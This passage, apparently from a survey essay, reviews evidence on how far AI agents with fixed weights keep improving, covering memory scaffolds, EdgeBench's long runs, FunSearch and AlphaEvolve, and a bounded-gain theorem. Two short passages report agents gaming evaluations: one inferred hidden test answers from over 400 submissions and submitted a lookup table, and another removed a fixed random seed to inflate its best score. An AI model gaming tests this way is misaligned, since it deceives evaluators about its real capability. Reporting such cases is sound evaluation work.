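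The model still has to find the stored text, follow it and combine it with what it knows. With the same skills and scaffold, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1. Reflexion did not help StarChat-beta, a weak open model from 2023, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. But a model's strength alone doesn't predict how much it benefits. Claude Opus 4.8 started at 45.7% and gained 8.4 points, while GPT-5.5 started higher, at 51.5%, and gained 15.8. The ability to follow written procedures seems to be partly separate from general strength, and it also limits how much a memory system can help.

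The amount of text a model can use at once is another limit. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes two usual remedies, in which the scaffold deletes old material by rule and the agent moves material to keep into files it can reopen. Both free up space, but the agent must then retrieve any removed material it needs.

### Whether the gains last

These experiments run for hundreds of tasks at most, and their headline numbers don't show whether the agents were still learning at the end. An agent with memory might average eight points higher than one without over a long stream of tasks because it learned a few general lessons early and kept a constant eight-point lead, or because its lead grew steadily from zero to sixteen. The agent is still improving only in the second case. Comparing the lead on early and late tasks of equal difficulty would distinguish the two. EdgeBench allows a related comparison,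 between an agent that keeps its experience and one that restarts independently.

Ouyang and colleagues give one example of continued learning. Their agent's first lessons about finding a user's information were about clicking the right links. Later lessons included double-checking identifiers and using search filters, and eventually cross-checking the results against the task. The researchers picked out this example themselves, and they didn't measure how much the later lessons helped.

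Over long use, stored lessons can also become outdated, a problem these tests hardly measure. WebArena's websites keep the same design throughout, so a lesson about where to find the order history stays true. A redesign of a real website could make hundreds of lessons wrong at once, and ReasoningBank would keep retrieving them because it never deletes anything. ACE partly addresses this by counting how often each item helps or harms. An outdated item would accumulate harmful counts, but only if the agent noticed that the item had misled it.

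## How performance rises during long runs of one fixed model

The memory experiments did not show whether an agent that keeps its experience is still improving when the run ends. In *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance's research group Seed let agents work on single hard tasks for 12 hours or more and recorded their scores throughout. The average scores of five models all followed a similar curve, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. The weights and scaffold stayed fixed during these runs, while the agent's files, notes and conversation changed. The curves therefore show how far one model and scaffold get with more time on a task, but not how far they could get if the scaffold were rewritten.

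### Half a day on one task

The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics, and 8 games. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language.

The agent works in an isolated environment where it can run its own tests. To get an official score, it submits its work to a second environment with hidden tests and receives whatever feedback the task allows. The benchmark software also scores the agent's files at fixed intervals without showing it the results.

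Hiding the tests did not always stop agents from gaming them. While Zhu and colleagues were developing a task on predicting fluid flow behind a cylinder, an agent made more than 400 submissions and worked out the hidden answers from the errors it got back. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped the tasks where they saw such tricks and restricted feedback and submissions.

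Each model had three 12-hour runs per task. The table shows the average best-so-far score, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
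| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

### The fitted curve

Zhu and colleagues describe these averages with a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^b}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the score after $t$ hours, and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The score reaches half of $S_{\max}$ at time $t_{\text{mid}}$. The exponent $b$ controls how concentrated the rise is. Reaching 90% of the ceiling takes 81 times as long as reaching 10% when $b = 1$, but only nine times as long when $b = 2$.

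Opus gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, then 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points in the next four two-hour periods. Part of this slowdown comes from measuring by the hour, since an agent that gained the same amount each time its running time doubled would also gain less each hour. But Opus's gains per doubling fell too, from 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4 to 4.1 between hours 4 and 8, and 3.2 between hours 6 and 12.

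The log-sigmoid that passes through Opus's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours has a ceiling of about 54.3, a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of about 50 minutes and a $b$ of about 1.06. At 6, 10 and 12 hours it gives 48.4, 50.7 and 51.3, all within 0.3 points of the measured 48.1, 50.9 and 51.3. If the curve held, another 12 hours of work would add only about 1.5 points.

Zhu and colleagues report an $R^2$ of at least 0.997 for every model on the full data, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit was nearly as good in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks with four models and in 72-hour runs on 18 tasks with two. Such high values are unsurprising, because a best-so-far score never falls and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, so most S-shaped curves will fit well. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 to 0.404 for three other S-shaped curves. A straight line in logarithmic time did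 clearly worse, at 0.717, which is better evidence than the high $R^2$ that the scores were leveling off.

The researchers also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point. This is a harder test, but the models gained only 2 to 4.5 points after hour 6, which left little change to predict.

The ceiling is the least certain part of the fit. A log-Gompertz curve, one of the three rivals, matches Opus's 12-hour score equally well when fitted through the same three points, but its ceiling is 55.1. A Weibull curve, which fits the later scores a little worse, has a ceiling of 51.7. GPT-5.5 scored below Opus at every checkpoint, but its log-sigmoid through the same hours has a higher ceiling than Opus's, at 55.8. All these curves have a ceiling by construction, so fitting them cannot prove that one exists. Zhu and colleagues interpret $S_{\max}$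 as the score attainable over the period they fitted, and note that it would shift if longer work brought new parts of a task within reach.

### Why the curve might have this shape

Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation. They treat a task as many small pieces of score, such as individual tests to pass, where finishing one piece can help with others. A program that runs makes its bugs easier to find, and a proved lemma shortens later proofs. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent already has. To make progress, the agent needs finished pieces to build on, which are a share $x$ of the total, and unfinished pieces to work on, which are the remaining $1-x$. If finished pieces help about equally with all the unfinished ones, the rate of progress is proportional to the product:

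$$\frac{dx}{d(\log t)}=b\,x(1-x).$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little is left.

The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty takes twice as much searching as the step before. An agent that searches at a steady pace then has to roughly double its total time to get one step further, so the difficulty it has reached grows like $\log t$.

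Dividing both sides by $x(1-x)$ and integrating, with $x = 1/2$ at $t_{\text{mid}}$, gives

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}=b\log\frac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}.$$

Solving for $x$ and multiplying by $S_{\max}$ produces the fitted curve.

The factor $x$ makes progress compound, because each success makes the next more likely, but the effect is weak. Early in a run, when $x$ is small, the solution is roughly proportional to $t^b$, so progress per hour accelerates only if $b$ is greater than 1. Opus's $b$ is barely above that, at 1.06, and the same calculation gives about 0.67 for GPT-5.5.

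The derivation also needs strong assumptions. Each piece must be a small part of the score, no single piece can block progress on many others, and the tasks being averaged must have similar midpoints and speeds. A proof that depends on one hard lemma violates the second assumption. Zhu and colleagues present their account as one mechanism that would be enough to produce the curve, and concede that their data can't rule out the closest alternatives.

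Scores on individual tasks rise much less smoothly than the average. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the detectors' raw data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score reached about 50 after one hour and 52.3 after four. It then rose to 59.7 over roughly the next hour, because the agent learned from the feedback that its model of the two black holes' motion was the main weakness and recalibrated it. By hour 12 the score was 67.0. Anyone who had stopped the run after four hours would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Distinguishing such a pause from a real plateau requires statistical tests.

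### Experience or lucky attempts

A best-so-far score can rise through luck alone if the agent submits often enough. During development of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed to make its results more variable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484.

To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus on 17 tasks under two conditions, with 12 hours per task in each. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the rise.

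However, learning does not explain all of the 6.9-point difference, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons. On a task like rewriting Git, a restart throws away working code, and two hours may be too short to write it again. Two attempts of six hours each might have come closer to the continuous run.

A long history can also hurt performance. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on long tasks the accumulated history eventually exceeded what agents could reason about, and their results became unstable. The EdgeBench agents may have avoided this because their scaffolds summarized old parts of the conversation and let the agents keep notes in files.

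Performance still depends on how much of the history the model can see. Zhu and colleagues tested Opus on 42 tasks with context windows (the text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 and one million tokens. With the larger window, Opus scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The two performance curves were nearly parallel, so the extra context raised performance but did not prevent the slowdown.

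This result complicates the comparison between models. Opus finished 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5 across the benchmark, but Opus mostly had the million-token window, while the scaffold condensed GPT-5.5's history at 256,000 tokens. The difference in context alone could explain Opus's lead.

Two changes to the scaffold raised average scores, but each lowered the score on some tasks. In the first, which the researchers tried on 14 tasks, the agent sets itself a goal at the start and keeps it active until it has checked the result. This raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. The second, the Ralph loop, repeatedly starts a fresh session that reads a progress file left by the last one. It added 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.5. A few of GPT-5.4's results come from a single run.

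### Newer models on the same tasks

Improvement slowed within each run, but newer models improved faster from the start. Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which first attempts by models released since September 2025 had scored similarly, averaging about 7 points. They defined learning speed as the points a model gained in two hours. This speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend across the leading models was a doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions set a new best score, though these models did not consistently submit more often.

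This suggests that a better model can raise scores throughout a run, even where giving the old model more hours adds little. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 allow the cleanest comparison because both used OpenAI's Codex scaffold with the same context setting. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 after two hours, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored after six. GPT-5.4 had more service interruptions, but most came after the sixth hour, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

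Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A company may tune a new model to its own scaffold, and a model that runs on faster servers gets more done in two hours. Across the full set of releases, context windows and scaffolds differed too, with the GPT models running in Codex and all the others in Claude Code. Models that make similar first attempts may also differ in knowledge that becomes useful only later in a task. Measuring the effect of the weights alone would require running old and new models in the same scaffold, with the same context window and the same number of tokens.

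The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured effort in tokens, so server speed did not affect the measure. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. With 50 million tokens per hacking task instead of 2.5 million, the estimated trend in ability over the past year's releases was about 60% steeper. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. On the medical tasks in HealthBench, every model leveled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work.

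In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result. The newer model again shifted the curve, but this curve shows the performance of people and AI working together, and the result comes from a pilot with one task.

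### Agents and people on long budgets

An earlier METR benchmark, RE-Bench (2024), set agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better on short time budgets, but the people gained more from additional time and overtook them on long ones. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, still considered this pattern accurate for most tasks, while allowing that it could change. Among the measures the note reviews is the "expenditure horizon", which Cunningham and colleagues introduced in 2026. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the scores that an agent and a person reach with budget $x$, the horizon is

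$$\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\},$$

the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. An agent whose curve flattens early can have a long horizon if it gets far enough ahead first.

Zhu and colleagues point to a programming contest where, as on RE-Bench, agents leveled off while strong human contestants kept improving. They add that the human scores may cover only the early part of a longer S-shaped curve.

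RE-Bench dates from 2024, and newer models can complete much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish work that would take a person about a week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

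Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long the agent runs, and the doubling comes from replacing one model with the next. A model could complete a week's worth of human work quickly and gain nothing from working longer. The time horizons are consistent with EdgeBench's finding that newer models get further, but they don't show whether any one of those models keeps improving for longer before its gains slow.

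## Evolutionary program search in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

On EdgeBench, every model's progress slowed within hours. But models with fixed weights have also beaten mathematical records, including one that had stood for 56 years, by writing thousands or millions of programs that a computer scored and fed back to them. This is the strongest evidence that a fixed model can keep discovering things. The two best-known systems that work this way, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both come from Google DeepMind.

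### The search loop

FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to $n = 6$.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, did not ask a model for the lists themselves. They wrote a short program that builds a cap set by adding one list at a time, always the one with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Each round has four steps:

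1. The system draws two earlier priority functions from a database, favoring high scorers and short programs.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labeled as versions 0 and 1, and adds an empty version 2 for the model to complete.
3. It runs the new function and scores it by the size of the resulting cap set.
4. It discards the function if it crashes, runs too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise it adds the function to the database, even if the score is low.

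The database is divided into separate populations called islands, and both functions in a prompt come from the same island. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. A population can get stuck when small changes to its programs no longer help, and the resets shift its share of the computation to a more promising population.

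Within an island, the system groups programs that score the same on every input. It picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is now the number of programs on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. At $T = 1$, a group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. At $T = 0.25$ it is 55 times as likely. $T$ falls as programs accumulate and jumps back up after every $N$ of them, so the search alternates between trying many groups and concentrating on the best.

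FunSearch improves only the programs. The weights of its model, Codey, and the rules for sampling and resetting stay fixed. The program database affects the next proposal, but a search on another problem starts without it. Some later systems change part of the search procedure during a run. AlphaEvolve, for example, can evolve some of the instructions in its prompts.

### Cap sets and bin packing

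In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of size 512, larger than any found before, but only four of 140 runs succeeded. At that success rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would have missed it 56% of the time, and might have mistaken the lack of progress for the model's limit. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

Success was more common on a related problem about admissible sets, which combine small cap sets into large ones. There, 60% of runs found a full-size admissible set. This set raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program that produced the set and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates. They restricted the search to symmetric sets and reached 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after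 people had used the program to redefine the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the total increase the largest in 20 years, although it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756.

FunSearch also evolved rules for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. No rule can use fewer bins than that minimum, so further search could save almost none on these sets, whichever model wrote the programs.

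The method needs a fast evaluator and a score that reflects partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because they saw no obvious way to score a partly correct proof.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its prompts can also include test results, equations and research papers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Gemini 2.0 Flash generates many proposals quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones. Thousands of samples are enough, compared with millions for FunSearch.

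AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 uses 49. The advantage over Strassen's method grows with size, because one can cut a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat the blocks as entries and repeat. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of this need $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, about 10% fewer.

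AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical search algorithm and rewrote parts of it, including the optimizer and the measure of error, over 15 successive changes. The improved algorithm then found the method that uses 48 multiplications. The evaluator rounded the method's numbers to integers or half-integers and checked that the result was exact. In all, AlphaEvolve improved the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix sizes.

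Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal. The improvements were often tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record.

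AlphaEvolve's ablations plotted performance against the share of the computing budget used. Removing evolution, so that the model received the same starting program every time, lowered results on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Using only the smaller model also lowered results on matrix multiplication. FunSearch, by contrast, had not benefited from larger models, perhaps because it showed the model so little about the problem that the model served mainly as a source of varied code.

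### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in their paper *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. The researchers mostly had the model write search programs rather than solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early programs tended to make large changes, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments.

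A plateau can be misleading, as happened with a problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves. The goal was to raise a lower bound that cannot exceed 1. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised it from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours it also found that gradient-based methods work well, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. Georgiev and colleagues believe that more steps would raise the bound further.

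A small hint could improve results as much as a longer run. On a problem about finding the smallest possible Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve first found only fairly large ones. After the researchers told it the size of the smallest known construction, but not how to build it, AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually matched that size. The model could evidently write the necessary programs, but the search had not found them without the hint. On another problem, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the researchers showed it code for a known construction.

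Whether a stronger model was worth its price depended on the problem. On a simple problem similar to the overlap problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. From their work with AlphaEvolve and the models of 2025, Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

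*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the best upper bound on $\omega$ to 2.371177. Roughly, $\omega$ is the smallest exponent for which one can multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^\omega$ steps. The improvement is comparable to most since 1990, but according to the paper, much larger improvements will probably need new mathematical ideas. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find structures that advance complexity theory.

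Open-source versions have also done well. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports beating AlphaEvolve at packing 26 circles into a square after trying fewer than 150 programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a search based on OpenEvolve, another open-source version, to construct grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern.

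### How scores rise during a search

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs across four open systems, with 100 steps in each run. In the typical pattern, which they call "jackpot-then-flat", the best score jumps and then stops improving, and most of the budget goes into programs that contribute nothing to the final one.

Such a curve would appear even if the system learned nothing and no ceiling existed. Suppose each new program's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, without ties. The newest of $n$ programs is then the best so far with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of records after $n$ programs is

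$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

This is about 5.2 for 100 programs and 7.5 for 1,000. The last 900 programs together add only 2.3 records.

If the programs in a run were independent draws, the best one would be equally likely to appear at any point, so in the median run it would appear halfway through. In the recorded runs on programming contests, the median was 49% of the way through, about what chance alone would produce. On mathematical problems it was 75%, which suggests that later proposals were better than earlier ones. The comparison is rough, because a search that improves early and then gets stuck could also produce a median near 50%.

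The search caused some of the waste. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or speed were more likely to raise the score. Some gains also appeared only on the public tests. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

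### Resampling at equal cost

If luck explains much of the curve, a simpler method might do as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simpler methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Random sampling asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection from the previous batch, without favoring high scores. On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per method per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of the comparisons with it.

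Gideoni and colleagues argue that how people set up a problem matters more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The original formulation had limited the earlier results. Prompts mattered too, as ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in three of three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

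The best reply comes from *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which counted every token. It gave each method 600,000 tokens, about four dollars' worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Refinement methods show the model its program and the test results, then prompt it for a better version. Independent refinement starts over after six versions, while FlashEvolve usually starts its next attempt from the best program so far.

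| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Refinement beat random sampling by 116 to 133 points although it tested about half as many programs, so feedback helped more than extra attempts. ShinkaEvolve did poorly partly because it fills its prompts with programs from its archive, so each new program uses many tokens. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. On two other sets of problems, however, refinement's lead over random sampling was too small to distinguish from chance.

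Building on the best program also brought no detectable benefit over starting again from the problem statement. At this budget, anything the search accumulated beyond six versions added too little to measure. The result may differ at larger budgets. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while neither ShinkaEvolve nor the baselines got past 438 with $20. AlphaEvolve probably had far more computation and more expert knowledge in its prompts, but its own ablation on this problem also favored evolution.

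The objection weakens the case for elaborate search much more than the case for fixed models. If random sampling from an unchanged model can match published records, the model could already write the necessary programs, and the search only had to find them.

### Many discoveries by an unchanged agent

Each search levels off because its best program nears the optimum or the limit of what the formulation allows, or because better proposals become too rare to wait for. A new problem starts a new search, with its own room for improvement. AlphaEvolve beat the record on about one problem in five, so another 50 equally suitable problems would yield about ten more records. The total could keep growing as long as people supplied such problems.

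The number of discoveries would grow at a steady rate at best, because the search on the fiftieth problem starts with the same weights and procedure as the search on the first. An agent that had become more capable would need fewer samples on the fiftieth problem, or would succeed where the earlier agent failed. AlphaEvolve's experiments don't show this, since finding a better sphere arrangement doesn't help the next search for a matrix multiplication algorithm. Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up its data centers and the training of Gemini, but those speedups don't change the model that found them. Suitable problems may also become scarcer, because the easy improvements tend to be found first.

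Some experience carries over between problems. Georgiev and colleagues got better results when one run covered several related problems, because a program that worked for one size or dimension was a good starting point for others. Part of the learning was also their own, since they got better at writing prompts as the project went on. They needed a few hours at most, on average, to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An agent that took over this work and kept what it learned would be improving its scaffold.

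Program search can also look for better scaffolds, and a discovery would then make the agent more capable. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano on competition mathematics, using ShinkaEvolve, ADAS and random sampling to search for scaffolds on the 2024 problems. The accuracy of every chosen scaffold fell by more than ten points on the 2025 problems, where all of them did worse than a simple majority vote, whose accuracy fell by about five. The searches had tested each scaffold on so few questions that they mostly picked scaffolds that had scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising candidates more often, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

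## The argument that a fixed model sets a ceiling

Most of the runs described so far eventually slowed down, but we can't conclude from them that the weights were responsible, because an untried scaffold might have gone further. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue mathematically that an agent with fixed weights must eventually reach a ceiling, although its progress may be uneven until then. The mathematics is short and correct, but how far it applies to real agents depends on two assumptions that nobody has tested.

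### The bounded-gain theorem

Suppose an agent revises its work in rounds. Let $V_t$ be its score after round $t$, let $B$ be a number that the score can never exceed, and suppose that round $t$ raises the expected score by at least $\eta_t>0$. Then for any number of rounds $T$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[V_T] &\ge V_0+\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T &&\text{(add up the gains)}\\
\mathbb{E}[V_T] &\le B &&\text{(the score cannot exceed } B)\\
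\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T &\le B-V_0 &&\text{(combine the two lines).}
\end{aligned}$$

If a fixed model sets a ceiling on an agent's performance, the gains from an endless series of scaffold improvements must shrink toward zero, because otherwise their sum would eventually exceed the ceiling.

One of the invented agents compared earlier started at 10 on a scale that ends at 100, and its gains halved in every round. Those gains add up to 64 points, so its score never passes 74. The theorem would have allowed a gain of 90 points, since it only limits the total gain and doesn't predict where an agent will level off.

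The gains don't have to shrink from one round to the next, either. An agent with the same start could gain one point in each of fifty rounds and then 25 points in the next. The theorem only limits how often large gains can happen. With 90 points available, at most 18 rounds can bring five points or more. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that each gain is smaller than the last, although their description of the result as "strict diminishing returns" suggests it.

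### Two assumptions about the weights

Nothing in the theorem refers to a model. To apply it to an agent with weights $W$ and scaffold $C$, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume two things:

1. Rewriting $C$ can enlarge the set of results that the agent can reach, even though $W$ stays the same.
2. There is a highest score $V^*(W)$, which depends only on the weights, and no scaffold that the model can construct will take the agent above it.

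With $V^*(W)$ in place of $B$, the theorem limits the agent's total gain to $V^*(W)-V_0$. Only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise that limit. But because of the first assumption, fixed weights don't guarantee the steady, predictable slowdown that a safety auditor might hope for. The agent might stay at 40 points for ten rounds because it has exhausted what its tools allow, then write a better tool and reach 60 within three more rounds.

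Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, provide some evidence for the first assumption. They tested whether an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the preferences of an invented user. A written instruction to end text messages with the user's first name cut violations from 100% to zero, but one to keep a running total of payments to each recipient left violations at 44%. They observed no further violations after adding a program that rejected wrong totals and made the agent try again. Someone who had tested only written instructions could have mistaken the 44% for the model's limit.

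Higher scores alone are weaker evidence for this assumption. *Raven* (2026) reports that an evolved scaffold raised the single-attempt success rate of Qwen3.6-27B on unseen tasks from seven benchmarks by as much as 15.4 points. The agent may now solve tasks it could not solve before, or it may solve in one attempt what it could already solve in ten. Telling these apart requires measuring coverage over many attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose to do so while adding tools one at a time to a fixed model. If coverage levels off at the same value with every set of tools, the first assumption is wrong for those tools.

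No experiment of this kind could confirm the second assumption, since there would always be scaffolds left to try. But there is evidence that a scaffold's value depends on the weights. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found that skills that helped the strongest models did not help weak models and sometimes hurt them, even though the skills already contained the requirements that the weak models violated. The paper traced the problem to how the skills were written, so the weights did not account for all of the apparent limit. With guidance on the typical failures, weak models could improve their own skills over five rounds.

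### Picking the best of several agents

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ask whether a group of agents can pass the ceiling of its best member. Suppose $k$ agents use scaffolds $C_1,\dots,C_k$, and someone always picks the best of their answers. If $V^*(W,C_i)$ is the highest value that agent $i$ can reach, the ceiling of the group is

$$V^*_{\text{group}}=\max_i V^*(W,C_i).$$

The group's ceiling equals that of its best agent, because every answer the group can submit comes from one of its members. The researchers first conjectured that a group could sometimes do better, but they found a counterexample while checking their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. If two agents can each reach only one answer, and those answers are different but equally good, choosing between them gains nothing.

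The paper extends the result to agents that work in rounds and continue from the best answer so far. In each round, the group's guaranteed gain is as large as that of that round's best agent, but the total gain has the same limit as before. The paper therefore advises upgrading the model before adding more agents.

In this result, "ceiling" means the highest value on any task, not the average over a set of tasks. Suppose agent A solves the first five of ten tasks and agent B solves the other five. Each agent can solve some task perfectly, so each has the maximum ceiling, and so does the pair. But each agent alone scores 50%, while someone who always picked the better answer would score 100%. Although a group can't do better than its best member on any single task, it can do better over a whole benchmark if its members fail on different tasks and something reliable chooses between their answers.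 The result therefore doesn't prove that the model should be upgraded first, though that may still be good advice.

### How much the theorem explains

A student taking an exam scored out of 100 also runs out of points to gain, as would a superintelligence. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make the exam comparison themselves, and report that programmers working before AI tools also changed less and less code over a session. The theorem therefore can't be used to show a limit specific to agents or fixed weights.

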